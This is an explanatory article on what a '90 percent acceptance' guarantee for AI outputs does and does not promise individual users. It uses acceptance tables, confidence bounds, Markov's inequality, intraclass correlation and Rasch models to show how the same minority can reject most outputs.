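# When the same minority keeps rejecting AI outputs that 90 percent of people accept

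## What does a 90 percent acceptance guarantee say?

A 90 percent acceptance guarantee is a developer's claim that at least nine in ten of the people an AI system affects find its outputs tolerable. The claim matters most where people disagree about what the system should do. A chatbot, for example, answers questions about diet, religion and immigration, and by default it gives everybody roughly the same kind of answer. OpenAI wrote in *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a survey of over 1,000 people about how AI models should behave, that no single set of behaviours is ever likely to suit everyone. A developer can still count how many people find an output tolerable, but that count doesn't show who rejects it. The people who reject one output may be different from those who reject the next, or they may be the same people every time.

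Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the data from that survey in *CoVal*. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts, with four AI-written answers to each, and could flag any answer as unacceptable. One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. Thirteen of the fourteen participants who judged the answers accepted one that listed environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and left the decision to the reader. The fourteenth flagged all four answers. The same fourteen people also judged answers to a question about whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens. Everyone accepted the most balanced answer except the person who had flagged all the answers about beef. Both answers therefore have 93 percent acceptance. Two prompts are far too few to establish a pattern, but the same person could reject hundreds of outputs, and each would still have 93 percent acceptance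 if the other thirteen accepted it.

### Acceptance and the acceptance table

Acceptance is a person's yes-or-no judgement that an output is tolerable to them, even if it is not their favourite. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) models this with a personal threshold $\tau_i$. Person $i$ attaches a value $u_i(c)$ to each option $c$ and accepts every option whose value is at least $\tau_i$. Two people can therefore rank the options identically and still accept different ones, because one of them has a lower threshold. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) uses the same kind of threshold and asks only yes-or-no questions, because approval processes in practice ask stakeholders whether a proposed deployment is acceptable, often compared with the system already in use. They do not ask stakeholders to put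 a value on every possible outcome.

Real judgements don't always fit the model. In the CoVal data, a person may rank an answer they flagged above one they didn't flag, so Dong and colleagues had to adjust their rules.

An acceptance table has one row per person and one column per output, and each cell records whether that person accepts or rejects that output. The average of a column is the share of people who accept that output, and a 90 percent guarantee is normally a claim about this share. The average of a row is the share of outputs that one person accepts.

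Dong and colleagues study the rule behind such a guarantee, which lets an option through if at least a fixed share of people accept it. They prove that rules of this kind are the only ones with four properties:

- The verdict on an option depends only on people's judgements of that option.
- Swapping the names of the people changes nothing.
- Options that everyone values equally get the same verdict.
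- An extra acceptance never turns a pass into a fail.

The first two together mean that the rule uses only the total of each column. This lets an auditor check outputs one at a time and in any order, but it discards all the information in the rows. Dong and colleagues point out that information is also lost within a single column, because the count is the same whether the objectors are scattered people with mild complaints or a cohesive minority who all rank the option near the bottom.

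### Why a developer would settle for 90 percent

An output that everyone accepts would remove the difficulty, but often none exists. Choo and colleagues give a minimal example with two people and two options, A and B. One person values only A and the other values only B. The developer can mix the options, for instance by sending part of the traffic to A and the rest to B. The first person accepts the mixture only if A gets at least 60 percent of the traffic, and the second only if A gets at most 40 percent, so no mixture satisfies both.

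The same thing happens with real judgements. Dong and colleagues took 319 CoVal prompts on which at least one participant had rejected at least one answer. On 175 of them, at least one of the four answers had no rejecters. On the other 144, each answer had at least one. These panels were small, and unanimity gets harder as a panel grows. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of rejecting an answer, fourteen people would all accept it 87 percent of the time, while 1,000 people would all accept it about once in 23,000 tries. Getting a fixed share of people to accept does not get harder in this way. Withholding the answer does not guarantee unanimity either, because a refusal is also an output that people can reject.

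Choo and colleagues argue that if no option is acceptable to everyone, the options are inadequate, and the developer should add safeguards or design new options instead of searching the old ones for longer. That is sound advice while better options remain to be found, but it doesn't help once someone's bar is higher than anything the system could produce. A developer who still insists on unanimity then gives that person a veto over every answer. The usual compromise is to require a supermajority, though 90 percent has no special status. Dong and colleagues treat the threshold as a choice that depends on the application, with 90 percent right for some settings and 40 percent enough for others.

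### Three claims that share a name

At least three different claims go by the name of "90 percent acceptance".

| Claim | What has to be true | Lowest possible acceptance over the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| Per-output guarantee | For each output, at least 90 percent of people accept it | 90 percent |
| Pooled guarantee | A randomly drawn person accepts a randomly drawn output with probability at least 0.9 | 90 percent |
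| 90/90 claim | At least 90 percent of the outputs each have the acceptance of at least 90 percent of people | 81 percent |

The per-output guarantee implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. With 1,000 people and 100 outputs, if 899 people accept each of 99 outputs and 999 accept the last one, there are 90,000 acceptances in 100,000 person-output pairs. The pooled guarantee holds, although 99 of the 100 outputs miss the 90 percent mark. The 90/90 claim can hold even when the pooled guarantee fails. If exactly 900 people accept each of 90 outputs and nobody accepts the remaining ten, the claim is true, but overall acceptance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

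*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction for prediction algorithms in general. Most earlier guarantees limit the average loss. The paper argues that this is not enough when the distribution of errors matters, and it constructs limits on quantiles of the loss instead, such as its 90th percentile. If the loss of an output is the share of people who reject it, the pooled guarantee keeps the average loss at or below 0.1, so well-liked outputs can make up for disliked ones. The 90/90 claim keeps the 90th percentile of the loss at or below 0.1, but it doesn't limit how bad the worst tenth of outputs may be.

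The pooled guarantee also depends on how the developer randomly draws outputs. An answer the system gives a million times a day and an answer it gives once a year each fill one column. A developer who draws outputs from real traffic will therefore get a different figure from one who gives every column equal weight, and a published figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method the developer used.

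The per-output guarantee is the strongest of the three, so any problem that remains under it can also arise under the other two. It is therefore the right version to test, and the per-person question in the next section starts from it.

### The share and the confidence in it

A developer can rarely ask everyone, so it asks a sample of raters, and the guarantee then includes a second percentage. In the sentence "at least 90 percent of people accept this output, with 95 percent confidence", the 90 percent refers to the whole population. The 95 percent describes the sampling method, which would overstate the true share at most 5 percent of the time if the developer repeated it many times. Raising the confidence to 99 percent would not change how many people accept the output.

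The standard way to get from a sample to such a statement is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write out its equations and apply them to the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Suppose $x$ of $n$ raters accept an output. The lower bound is the acceptance share $p$ at which a result this good or better would have only a small probability $\delta$:

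$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}=\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this gives a one-sided lower bound at 95 percent confidence. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also uses the one-sided version for pass/fail tests. Nazeri and colleagues want an upper bound too, so they put half of the error on each side. When every rater accepts, the equation reduces to $p=\delta^{1/n}$.

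If 90 of 100 raters accept an output, the lower bound on the acceptance rate is a little under 84 percent. At least 96 of the 100 have to accept it to support a claim of 90 percent. If every rater accepts it, a panel of 29 is enough.

Researchers already certify language models in this way. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for it. A program draws prompts independently from a distribution the tester defines, runs the model on each, counts the desirable responses and computes the interval from that count and the number of prompts. One result, with 95 percent confidence, is that the model Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. For an acceptance guarantee, the tester would draw people instead of prompts and count those who accept.

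Certifying a stricter error limit takes more data, so a system can meet the limit and still lack the data to prove it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test of small models that answer a question only when their confidence reaches a threshold and defer the rest. With an error limit of 20 percent on the questions answered, three combinations of model and question set passed, one of them by answering only 44 percent of the questions. With a limit of 10 percent, none passed, even though one model answered nearly all its test questions with an error rate of 8.1 percent.

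The per-output guarantee requires even more raters, because it covers all the outputs at once. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence in 100 outputs together can divide the permitted error of 0.05 among them, which leaves 0.0005 for each. A unanimous panel then needs 73 raters per output instead of 29. If a system keeps producing new outputs, testing a random sample can support a claim about most of them, like the 90/90 claim, but a claim about every output requires checking each one before anybody sees it.

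### Three tables with the same column totals

Suppose we know, without sampling, whether each of 1,000 people accepts each of 100 outputs. If exactly 100 people reject each output, every output just meets the 90 percent guarantee, and there are 10,000 rejections in total. Those rejections can be distributed among the people in very different ways.

In the fixed-bloc case the same 100 people reject every output, and the other 900 accept everything. In the rotating case everyone rejects exactly 10 outputs. For example, ten groups of 100 could take turns, with the first group rejecting outputs 1, 11, 21 and so on. In the mixed case 100 people reject 82 outputs each and the other 900 reject 2 each. For every output, 82 of the rejecters come from the small group and 18 from the large one.

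| Case | People | Outputs each of them rejects | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-bloc | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotating | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Mixed | 100 | 82 | 8,200 |
| | 900 | 2 | 1,800 |

Nobody who sees only the column totals can tell these tables apart. Under a threshold rule, the verdict on a column doesn't depend on who accepted or on the other columns, which are properties that Dong and colleagues identified. We can therefore reshuffle the people separately within each column without changing any verdict, and enough reshuffling turns the rotating table into the fixed-bloc table.

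The difference is also easy to miss in ordinary English. "Ninety percent of people accept every output" can mean that the same 90 percent accept all the outputs, or that 90 percent accept each one, though not necessarily the same people each time. Both readings are true in the fixed-bloc case, where the same 900 people accept all 100 outputs. Only the second is true in the rotating case, where 900 people accept each output but nobody accepts all of them.

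The two tables can give different results when a developer samples people and asks each of them about many outputs. Suppose it picks ten people at random and has each judge all 100 outputs, for a total of 1,000 judgements. In the rotating case, exactly 900 of these will be acceptances, whichever ten people it picks. In the fixed-bloc case, the sample has about a 35 percent chance of including nobody from the bloc, and then all 1,000 judgements will be acceptances. If the developer entered that result into the Clopper-Pearson formula as 1,000 independent successes, it would report a lower bound of 99.7 percent, although the true acceptance rate is 90 percent. The formula requires independent draws, and only the ten people were drawn independently, so the result supports a lower bound of only 74 percent.

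## What does the guarantee promise one particular person?

A per-output guarantee limits how many people may reject each output, but not how many outputs one person may reject. In the fixed-bloc case, each member of the bloc rejects every output, and the developer's claim is still true.

Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019) point out in *Average Individual Fairness* that a classifier's error rate means little to an individual because it is an average over the population. An output's acceptance rate is the same kind of average.

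Software reliability engineers know that one person may often enter the inputs that make a program fail, while another person running the same program almost never does. Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a reliability claim about a language model must state which users it covers and under what conditions. Users can also differ in what they count as a failure, and that difference alone is enough to produce the fixed-bloc case, where everyone sees the same 100 outputs.

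### How many people can reject most outputs?

Limiting how many people reject each output also limits how many people can reject a large share of the outputs. If each of 100 outputs has at most 100 rejecters, the acceptance table contains at most 10,000 rejections, or an average of ten for each of the 1,000 people. Suppose $n$ people reject at least 50 outputs each. Together they make at least $50n$ rejections, and $50n$ can't exceed 10,000. So at most 200 people, or 20 percent, can reject at least half of the outputs.

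The same count works for any level of rejection. Let $r_i$ be the personal rejection rate of person $i$, let $N$ be the number of people, and let $S(t)$ be the share of people who reject at least a fraction $t$ of the outputs. Those people contribute at least $t\,S(t)\,N$ to the sum of all the personal rates, and the guarantee keeps that sum at or below $0.1N$:

$$t\,S(t)\,N\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\;\le\;0.1N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S(t)\le\frac{0.1}{t}$$

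| Share of outputs rejected | Largest possible share of people who reject at least that many |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 10 percent |
| 80 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 20 percent |
| 25 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percent | 100 percent |

Statisticians call this Markov's inequality. Voting theorists reached the same bound from a puzzle named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which most voters can be on the losing side of most votes. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three proposals. Two voters favour all three proposals, and each of the other three favours a different one and opposes the rest. Every proposal passes three to two, but three of the five voters are on the losing side of two of the three votes.

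Wagner (1984) proved in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* that if the winning sides contain on average at least a share $1-\alpha\beta$ of the voters, then at most a share $\beta$ of the voters can disagree with more than a share $\alpha$ of the results. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to one half shows that an average majority of three quarters is enough to prevent Anscombe's paradox. With 90 percent acceptance, $\alpha\beta$ is 0.1, which gives the bound in the table. So the guarantee promises the population as a whole that less than a fifth of people will be persistent dissenters, who reject more than half of the outputs.

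The bound is also tight, meaning that no smaller number would be correct. Suppose one bloc of 100 people rejects all the odd-numbered outputs and a separate bloc of 100 rejects all the even-numbered ones. Every output then has exactly 100 rejecters and meets the guarantee, yet 200 people, or 20 percent, each reject half of the outputs.

A similar arrangement exists for any list of personal totals that adds up to 10,000, as long as nobody's total exceeds 100. The first person rejects outputs from number 1 onwards until they reach their total, the second person continues from the next output, and so on, returning to output 1 after output 100. Nobody rejects the same output twice, because nobody rejects more than 100 in a row. The 10,000 rejections go round the 100 outputs exactly 100 times, so 100 different people reject each output.

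The pooled guarantee covers only the average over the whole table. If every output counts equally, any set of personal rejection rates that it permits is also possible under the per-output guarantee. The per-output guarantee is still worth having because it rules out outputs that nearly everyone rejects, but it doesn't lower any individual's highest possible rejection rate.

### One output and twenty outputs

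The difference between the tables doesn't show up if a person sees only one output. In the fixed-bloc case, a randomly chosen person has a 0.9 chance of being one of the 900 who accept everything, so they accept the output with probability 0.9. If rejections are instead independent, with everybody having a fresh 10 percent chance of rejecting each output, a randomly chosen person also accepts with probability 0.9.

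After twenty outputs in the fixed-bloc case, the person still has a 0.9 chance of having rejected none and a 0.1 chance of having rejected all twenty. With independent rejections, the chance of rejecting none is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, and the chance of rejecting all twenty is $0.1^{20}$.

The mixed case falls in between. The calculation assumes that each person's past rejection rate is their fixed chance of rejecting a new output, which is 82 percent in the small group of 100 people and 2 percent in the large group of 900.

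| Outputs rejected out of 20 | Fixed bloc | Mixed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 percent | 60 percent | 12 percent |
| One to nine | 0 | 30 percent | 88 percent |
| Ten or more | 10 percent | 10 percent | about 7 in a million |
| All twenty (included in the row above) | 10 percent | 0.2 percent | $10^{-20}$ |

The average number of rejections is two in every column. A developer who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer one column to another, but a user might. If rejections are independent, nearly everyone gets some outputs they find intolerable, but almost nobody gets them often. If the same bloc always rejects, nine in ten people never get an intolerable output, while the remaining tenth find every output intolerable.

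Vaccine researchers make the same comparison. Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, contrasts an "all-or-none" vaccine, which protects some people completely and the rest not at all, with a "leaky" one, which lowers everyone's risk at each exposure. If everyone is exposed once, a leaky vaccine that halves the risk performs as well as an all-or-none vaccine that protects half of them. Over nine exposures, the leaky vaccine would protect only about 0.2 percent of people ($0.5^9 \approx 0.002$), while the all-or-none vaccine would still protect half. Real vaccines may fit neither description. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* lists intermediate types, including one that gives some people partial protection and others none, much as the two groups in the mixed case have different rejection rates.

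Medicine also shows why the acceptance rate for a single output may not be the share of people who would accept every output. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, notes that a headache drug that works for everyone 60 percent of the time gives the same trial figure as one that always works for 60 percent of people. Only repeated tests on the same person can tell the two apart.

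When the same system serves people many times, the chance that it always fails someone matters more than the chance that it fails them once. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) define "systemic failure" as being failed by every decision-maker, as when every employer rejects a job applicant. They divide the observed share of such people by the share expected if each decision-maker's failures fell on people at random. If the same 10 percent of people rejected all twenty outputs, that ratio would be 0.1 divided by $10^{-20}$, or $10^{19}$. They single out highly accurate systems as a reason to make this comparison, because a good overall figure makes it easy to neglect the people the system always fails.

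### Who has a 90 percent chance?

When rejections are independent, the guarantee means that each person has a 90 percent chance of accepting a given output. In the fixed-bloc case, 900 people are certain to accept it and 100 are certain to reject it, so nobody's actual chance is 90 percent. Someone who knows the table but not which row is theirs can still reasonably put their own chance at 90 percent.

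*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses this difference in hiring. When every firm ranks applicants with the same fixed algorithm, applicants who don't know how it will rank them can still have a chance of a job between 0 and 1, even though one might think that each applicant's chance must be either 0 or 1. This is an epistemic chance, meaning a chance relative to what the applicants know. The 90 percent figure in the fixed-bloc case is also an epistemic chance. Whether such ignorance makes the arrangement any fairer is a separate moral question.

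In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) works out when a group's rate can serve as an individual's own. He imagines many students taking many examinations, whose results form a table laid out like an acceptance table. An observer could estimate the risk that a student called Karl will fail Statistics from Karl's results in other subjects (his row) or from other students' results in Statistics (the column). Both methods are reasonable for someone who knows little, but they will usually give different answers.

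Reading down the column is legitimate only if the observer regards the students as exchangeable. The observer must know nothing that distinguishes one student from another, so that shuffling their names would change none of the observer's probabilities. The students themselves don't have to be alike. Once the observer learns that Karl is very bright, the failure rate in Statistics no longer applies to him, even though it is still correct for the class.

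The 90 percent figure is a good estimate of one person's chance of accepting an output only if they know nothing that sets them apart from the average rater, and few chatbot users know so little about themselves. Someone who is certain that eating meat is murder can guess, before reading anything, that they will like a carefully balanced answer about beef less than the average rater will, so 90 percent is too high an estimate for them.

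A person who looks up the rate for people like themselves may find several different rates, because people can be alike in many ways. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes an insurer that wants to know the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. The insurer can group her with people of her age, weight or medical history, and each grouping may give a different death rate. If it counts only people identical to her in every way, the group is empty.

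Even when the rates are equal across all the available groups, an individual may learn nothing about their own risk. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a society split equally between men and women and between blue and green people. A classifier could jail all the blue men and green women, and nobody else. The rate would be 50 percent for men, women, blue people and green people, but each individual's risk would be either 0 or 100 percent.

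A life insurer can't estimate Alice's risk from her own record of outcomes, because she can die only once. But a person who uses an AI system every day soon has a record of the outputs they accepted and rejected, which can be used to estimate their own acceptance rate.

### What the first few reactions reveal

Take the mixed case again, with the same two fixed chances of rejection. Before seeing any outputs, a person who knows these numbers and nothing about themselves has a 10 percent chance of belonging to the small group, and a 90 percent chance of accepting the first output. Suppose they reject it. Bayes' rule gives their new chance of belonging to the small group:

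$$P(\text{small group}\mid\text{rejection})=\frac{0.1\times 0.82}{0.1\times 0.82+0.9\times 0.02}=0.82$$

We can also get the answer by counting. Each output has 100 rejecters, of whom 82 come from the small group, so a person who has just rejected an output has an 82 percent chance of belonging to that group. Their chance of accepting the next output is the average of the two groups' acceptance rates, weighted by the chance that they belong to each group. That gives $0.82\times0.18+0.18\times0.98$, or about 32 percent, down from 90 percent before the rejection.

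| Reactions so far | Chance of belonging to the small group | Chance of accepting the next output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| One acceptance | 2 percent | 96 percent |
| One rejection | 82 percent | 32 percent |
| One of each | 46 percent | 62 percent |
| Two rejections | 99.5 percent | 18 percent |

None of this contradicts the guarantee. After the first output, 900 people have a 96.4 percent chance of accepting the second and 100 people have a 32.4 percent chance, and the average is still 90 percent.

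In each of the other tables, rejecting one output implies a different chance of accepting the next. If rejections are independent, the chance stays at 90 percent. If a fixed bloc does all the rejecting, the chance drops to zero for its members. If ten groups take turns, as in the rotating case, a person who has just rejected output 1 will certainly accept the next nine. All these tables satisfy the same guarantee, so someone who knows only the guarantee cannot work out what their own rejection implies. They would need some information about the rows, such as the 82 percent and the 2 percent used here.

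A single reaction can also mislead when nobody knows how consistent a person's reactions are. Senn describes a trial in which 71 patients received two doses of a drug. Eight of them responded to the lower dose but not to the higher one, which contradicts how drugs are known to work. He concludes that the response probably varied from one occasion to the next rather than being a permanent trait of the patient. People's tolerance of AI outputs may vary in the same way, and a developer who labels someone a dissenter after one rejection makes the mistake Senn warns against.

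Differences between people's rejection rates may also develop over time. Dawid illustrates this with an urn that starts with one red ball for success and one green ball for failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, so early failures make later failures more likely. Urns that start out the same can therefore end up with any long-run failure rate between 0 and 1. Similarly, a user annoyed by the first few answers might become quicker to reject later ones. An auditor could then find persistent dissenters in a population where everyone began with the same chance of rejecting an answer.

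### A ceiling on personal rejection rates

To reassure an individual, a developer has to make a claim about rows, meaning each person's responses across all the outputs. The simplest is a ceiling, such as "nobody rejects more than 20 percent of the outputs". The rotating case meets this ceiling, but the fixed-bloc and mixed cases don't. If a person at the ceiling rejects each output independently with probability 0.2, their chance of rejecting ten or more out of twenty is about 0.3 percent. In the fixed-bloc and mixed cases, members of the small group are certain or almost certain to reject that many.

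The ceiling on each person's rejection rate has to be added to the per-output guarantee because the ceiling alone doesn't limit how many people can reject the same output. If all 1,000 people reject the same ten outputs and accept the other 90, each person rejects only 10 percent of the outputs, but nobody accepts those ten.

If a developer averages each person's scores and then averages those averages, the final number doesn't show how any one person fares. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) scores chatbots this way, averaging over each user's conversation turns and then over users, which stops heavy users from dominating the result. But in an acceptance table where everyone judges every output, this method gives the same 90 percent as before in both the fixed-bloc and rotating cases. The benchmark also reports the share of turns with low predicted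 satisfaction scores, but a single overall share can't show whether the low scores fall on the same users each time.

Kearns and colleagues define a guarantee that does apply to individual people. In their setup, each person faces many classification tasks, and a person's error rate is the average over those tasks. The guarantee requires nearly everyone's error rate to be close to a common value. They also prove that a rule learned from a sample with enough people and enough tasks can extend the guarantee to new people and new tasks. An acceptance ceiling would likewise need a sample with enough people as well as enough outputs, so asking ten people about thousands of outputs would not be sufficient.

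Equal rates are not necessarily low ones, however. Random guessing would satisfy the condition of Kearns and colleagues, with an error rate of 50 percent for everybody, which is why they also minimize the overall error. A ceiling limits the rejection rate directly. With a ceiling $c$ and a permitted share of exceptions $\beta$, it reads:

$$\text{share of people with } r_i>c\;\le\;\beta$$

The per-output guarantee already implies a weak version of this, since by the counting bound fewer than half of the people can reject more than 20 percent of the outputs. A developer could improve on that by showing that at most 1 percent do. But members of that 1 percent might still reject everything, and a person who suspects they belong to it would have little reason to feel reassured. The claim covers every individual only when $\beta=0$.

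The protection a ceiling gives also depends on which outputs it counts. Zhao calls the mix of requests and conditions that a system meets in actual use its "operational profile", and this mix differs between users. Suppose a person rejects only ten of the 100 outputs, the ten about diet. Their rejection rate across the table is 10 percent, but if they ask only about diet, they will reject every answer they get. A ceiling therefore protects them only if it applies to the outputs they receive.

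## How can repeated rejection be measured, and how common is it?

A developer can check whether people's personal rejection rates stay below a ceiling only if it has several judgements from each person. If it recruits new raters for every output, each rater judges only one, and the developer can estimate only the share of people who reject each output. That share is the same in the fixed-bloc, rotating and mixed cases, so recruiting more raters would make the estimates more precise without distinguishing between the cases.

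Measuring persistence requires at least two judgements from each person. If 1,000 people each judge two outputs picked at random, about 100 of them reject both in the fixed-bloc case, about 68 in the mixed case, and about 10 if rejections are independent.

Item-by-item analysis can't measure repeated rejection. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), for example, sorts the items in three benchmarks by how much human raters agree on them. Between 29 and 60 percent of the items had only partial consensus, and between 3 and 50 percent had low consensus. These figures show how many items divide people, but not whether the same few raters are in the minority each time.

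### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly one person's rejections go together across outputs. When 10 percent of people reject each output, it equals the variance of the personal rejection rates $r_i$ divided by 0.1 × 0.9:

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r_i)}{0.1\times 0.9}$$

The denominator, 0.09, is the largest possible variance for rejection rates that average 10 percent. The variance reaches 0.09 when a tenth of people reject everything and the rest reject nothing, so the correlation is 1 in the fixed-bloc case. In the rotating case, everyone has the same rate, so the variance and the correlation are both zero.

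In the mixed case, 100 people reject outputs at a rate of 0.82 and 900 at a rate of 0.02. The variance of these rates is $0.1\times0.72^2+0.9\times0.08^2=0.0576$, and the correlation is 0.0576/0.09, or 0.64. The chance that a randomly chosen person rejects two given outputs is the square of the average rate plus the variance, which is 0.01 + 0.0576, or 0.0676. If rejections were independent, it would be 0.01.

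A developer who doesn't know the personal rates can run this calculation backwards by taking the share of people who reject both of two outputs, subtracting 0.01 and dividing the result by 0.09. The developer should use many randomly chosen pairs of outputs, because a single pair can mislead. In the rotating case, the same hundred people reject outputs 1 and 11, but nobody rejects both outputs 1 and 2. Real outputs have the same problem, since two answers about beef will probably share more rejecters than an answer about beef and one about spreadsheets.

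The correlation does not determine how many persistent dissenters there are. The three populations below all have an average rejection rate of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.64.

| Population | Share who reject more than half of the outputs | Chance that a random person rejects three random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 percent reject everything, the rest reject 3.6 percent | 6.6 percent | 6.6 percent |
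| 10 percent reject 82 percent, the rest reject 2 percent (mixed case) | 10 percent | 5.5 percent |
| 14.8 percent reject 67.6 percent, the rest reject nothing | 14.8 percent | 4.6 percent |

A developer can't distinguish these populations with two judgements per person, but can begin to with three. Measuring the full spread of personal rejection rates takes even more judgements per person.

A low correlation is informative on its own, however. By a standard result called Cantelli's inequality, the share of people who reject at least half of the outputs can't exceed

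$$\frac{0.09\rho}{0.09\rho+0.4^2}$$

where 0.4 is the distance between the average rate of 10 percent and a rate of 50 percent. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 5.3 percent, much lower than the 20 percent that the per-output guarantee allows by itself. Once the correlation passes about 0.44, the formula gives more than 20 percent and adds nothing.

When records are short, some people will also look like dissenters by chance. If everyone has an independent 10 percent chance of rejecting each output and judges five of them, about nine people in 1,000 will reject three or more. A developer can identify apparent dissenters using half of the outputs, then look at how they judged the other half. Those identified by chance will reject about 10 percent of the second half, while members of the small group in the mixed case will reject about 82 percent. The developer can also shuffle the judgments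 within each column many times, so that a row no longer holds one person's judgments. If personal rejection rates vary more in the real table than in nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation.

### What 100,000 ratings are worth

Repeated judgements from one person partly duplicate each other. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which for $m$ judgements per person is

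$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would estimate the overall acceptance rate equally well. If 1,000 people each judge 100 outputs in the mixed case, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.64, or 64.4, so their 100,000 ratings are equivalent to about 1,550 independent ones. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.5 percentage points, but a developer who treated the ratings as independent would report 0.2.

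Asking the same people about more outputs hardly helps. If each of them judged 200 outputs, the 200,000 ratings would be worth only about four more independent ratings than before, and the total could never exceed 1,000/0.64, or about 1,560, however many outputs they judged. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which compares people with language models at predicting a group's views, derives a similar limit for averages of equally correlated predictions. Adding predictions shrinks one part of the error but leaves another part, which the paper calls the "correlation floor", unchanged.

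The best way to spend a fixed budget therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. These are the options for 10,000 ratings in the mixed case:

| People | Outputs each person judges | Worth in independent ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 2 | about 6,100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 1,480 |
| 100 | 100 | about 155 |

The top row gives the most accurate acceptance rate but no information about persistence. With ten outputs each, a developer could sort nearly everyone in the mixed case into the right group, because a member of the small group has a 99.6 percent chance of rejecting at least five. But the mixed case is unusually easy because no one's rejection rate falls between 2 and 82 percent. For someone who rejects about half of the outputs they see, even 100 judgements leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

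A person's rejection rate also depends on which outputs they judge. If Alice judges ten answers about abortion and Bob judges ten recipes, she may reject more of them even if the two are equally tolerant. A crossed design avoids this problem by having every rater judge every output. An analyst can then split the variation in the ratings into parts due to the rater, the output, and the interaction between them, which arises when particular raters react differently to particular outputs.

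*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) breaks down the variance in ratings for a benchmark in which people rate the emojis that language models choose for sentences. Leaving aside differences between the models, 29.1 percent of the variance came from which annotator gave the rating, 22.9 percent from the interaction of annotator and item, and only 7.3 percent from the items themselves. Each panel had just three annotators, too few to estimate how much people in general differ. The model Claude-3-Haiku finished anywhere from first to last depending on which annotator the researchers left out.

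Because this interaction is so large, a single rejection rate per person would hide people who reject outputs on only one topic, such as diet in the previous section's example.

### Conviction, harshness and inconsistency

Some raters may reject many outputs because they mark everything down, rather than out of conviction, and this can make an ordinary rater look like a persistent dissenter. Others rate the same output differently on different days, and this random inconsistency makes real persistence harder to detect.

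Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate harshness separately from the quality of the thing rated. The simplest version for yes-or-no judgements has one number $b_j$ for how objectionable output $j$ is and one number $h_i$ for how harsh person $i$ is:

$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ rejects }j)}{P(i\text{ accepts }j)}=b_j+h_i$$

Suppose a typical rater has a 2 percent chance of rejecting a mild output and a 30 percent chance of rejecting a contentious one. For a rater whose harshness is higher by 3, the model gives chances of 29 percent and 90 percent. This rater rejects a lot, but mostly the same outputs that other people dislike. The model doesn't fit someone who rejects every answer about meat, including the ones nearly everybody accepts, but almost nothing else. That poor fit is useful evidence of an objection that harshness can't explain.

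Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech. They use a fuller Rasch model, with separate terms for the comment, the survey question, the rater and the response category. The human scale comes from 11,143 people who labelled 50,070 comments. They use "severity" to mean the opposite of harshness, so a more severe rater has a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful. They explain that in the Rasch tradition, poor fit is information about the raters, the items or the concept, and researchers shouldn't adjust the model to remove it.

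A Rasch model can identify someone who rates harshly across the board, but not the reason. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, with ratings from 1,500 people in live conversations with 21 language models. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers imagine one participant who always gives high scores and another who always gives low ones. The second might simply tend to use the low end of any scale, or might belong to a community that all the models serve badly. They conclude that their data can't separate the two explanations.

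A common remedy is to standardize each person's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by the spread of their scores. Kirk and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to how the models ranked. But it can't be used to count persistent dissenters, because it gives everybody the same average score. The count would miss any community that the models really did serve badly, as well as people who rate everything low.

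Including outputs that hardly anybody could object to can help distinguish harsh raters from people who object to the content. By chance, eight people in PRISM rated the same reply to "hello", in which the model greeted them and offered help, and their scores ran from 21 to 100. Few people have convictions about a greeting, so most of that spread probably comes from how they use the slider. Someone who rejects both greetings and answers about religion may just be a harsh rater, but harshness alone is a poor explanation if they reject only the answers about religion.

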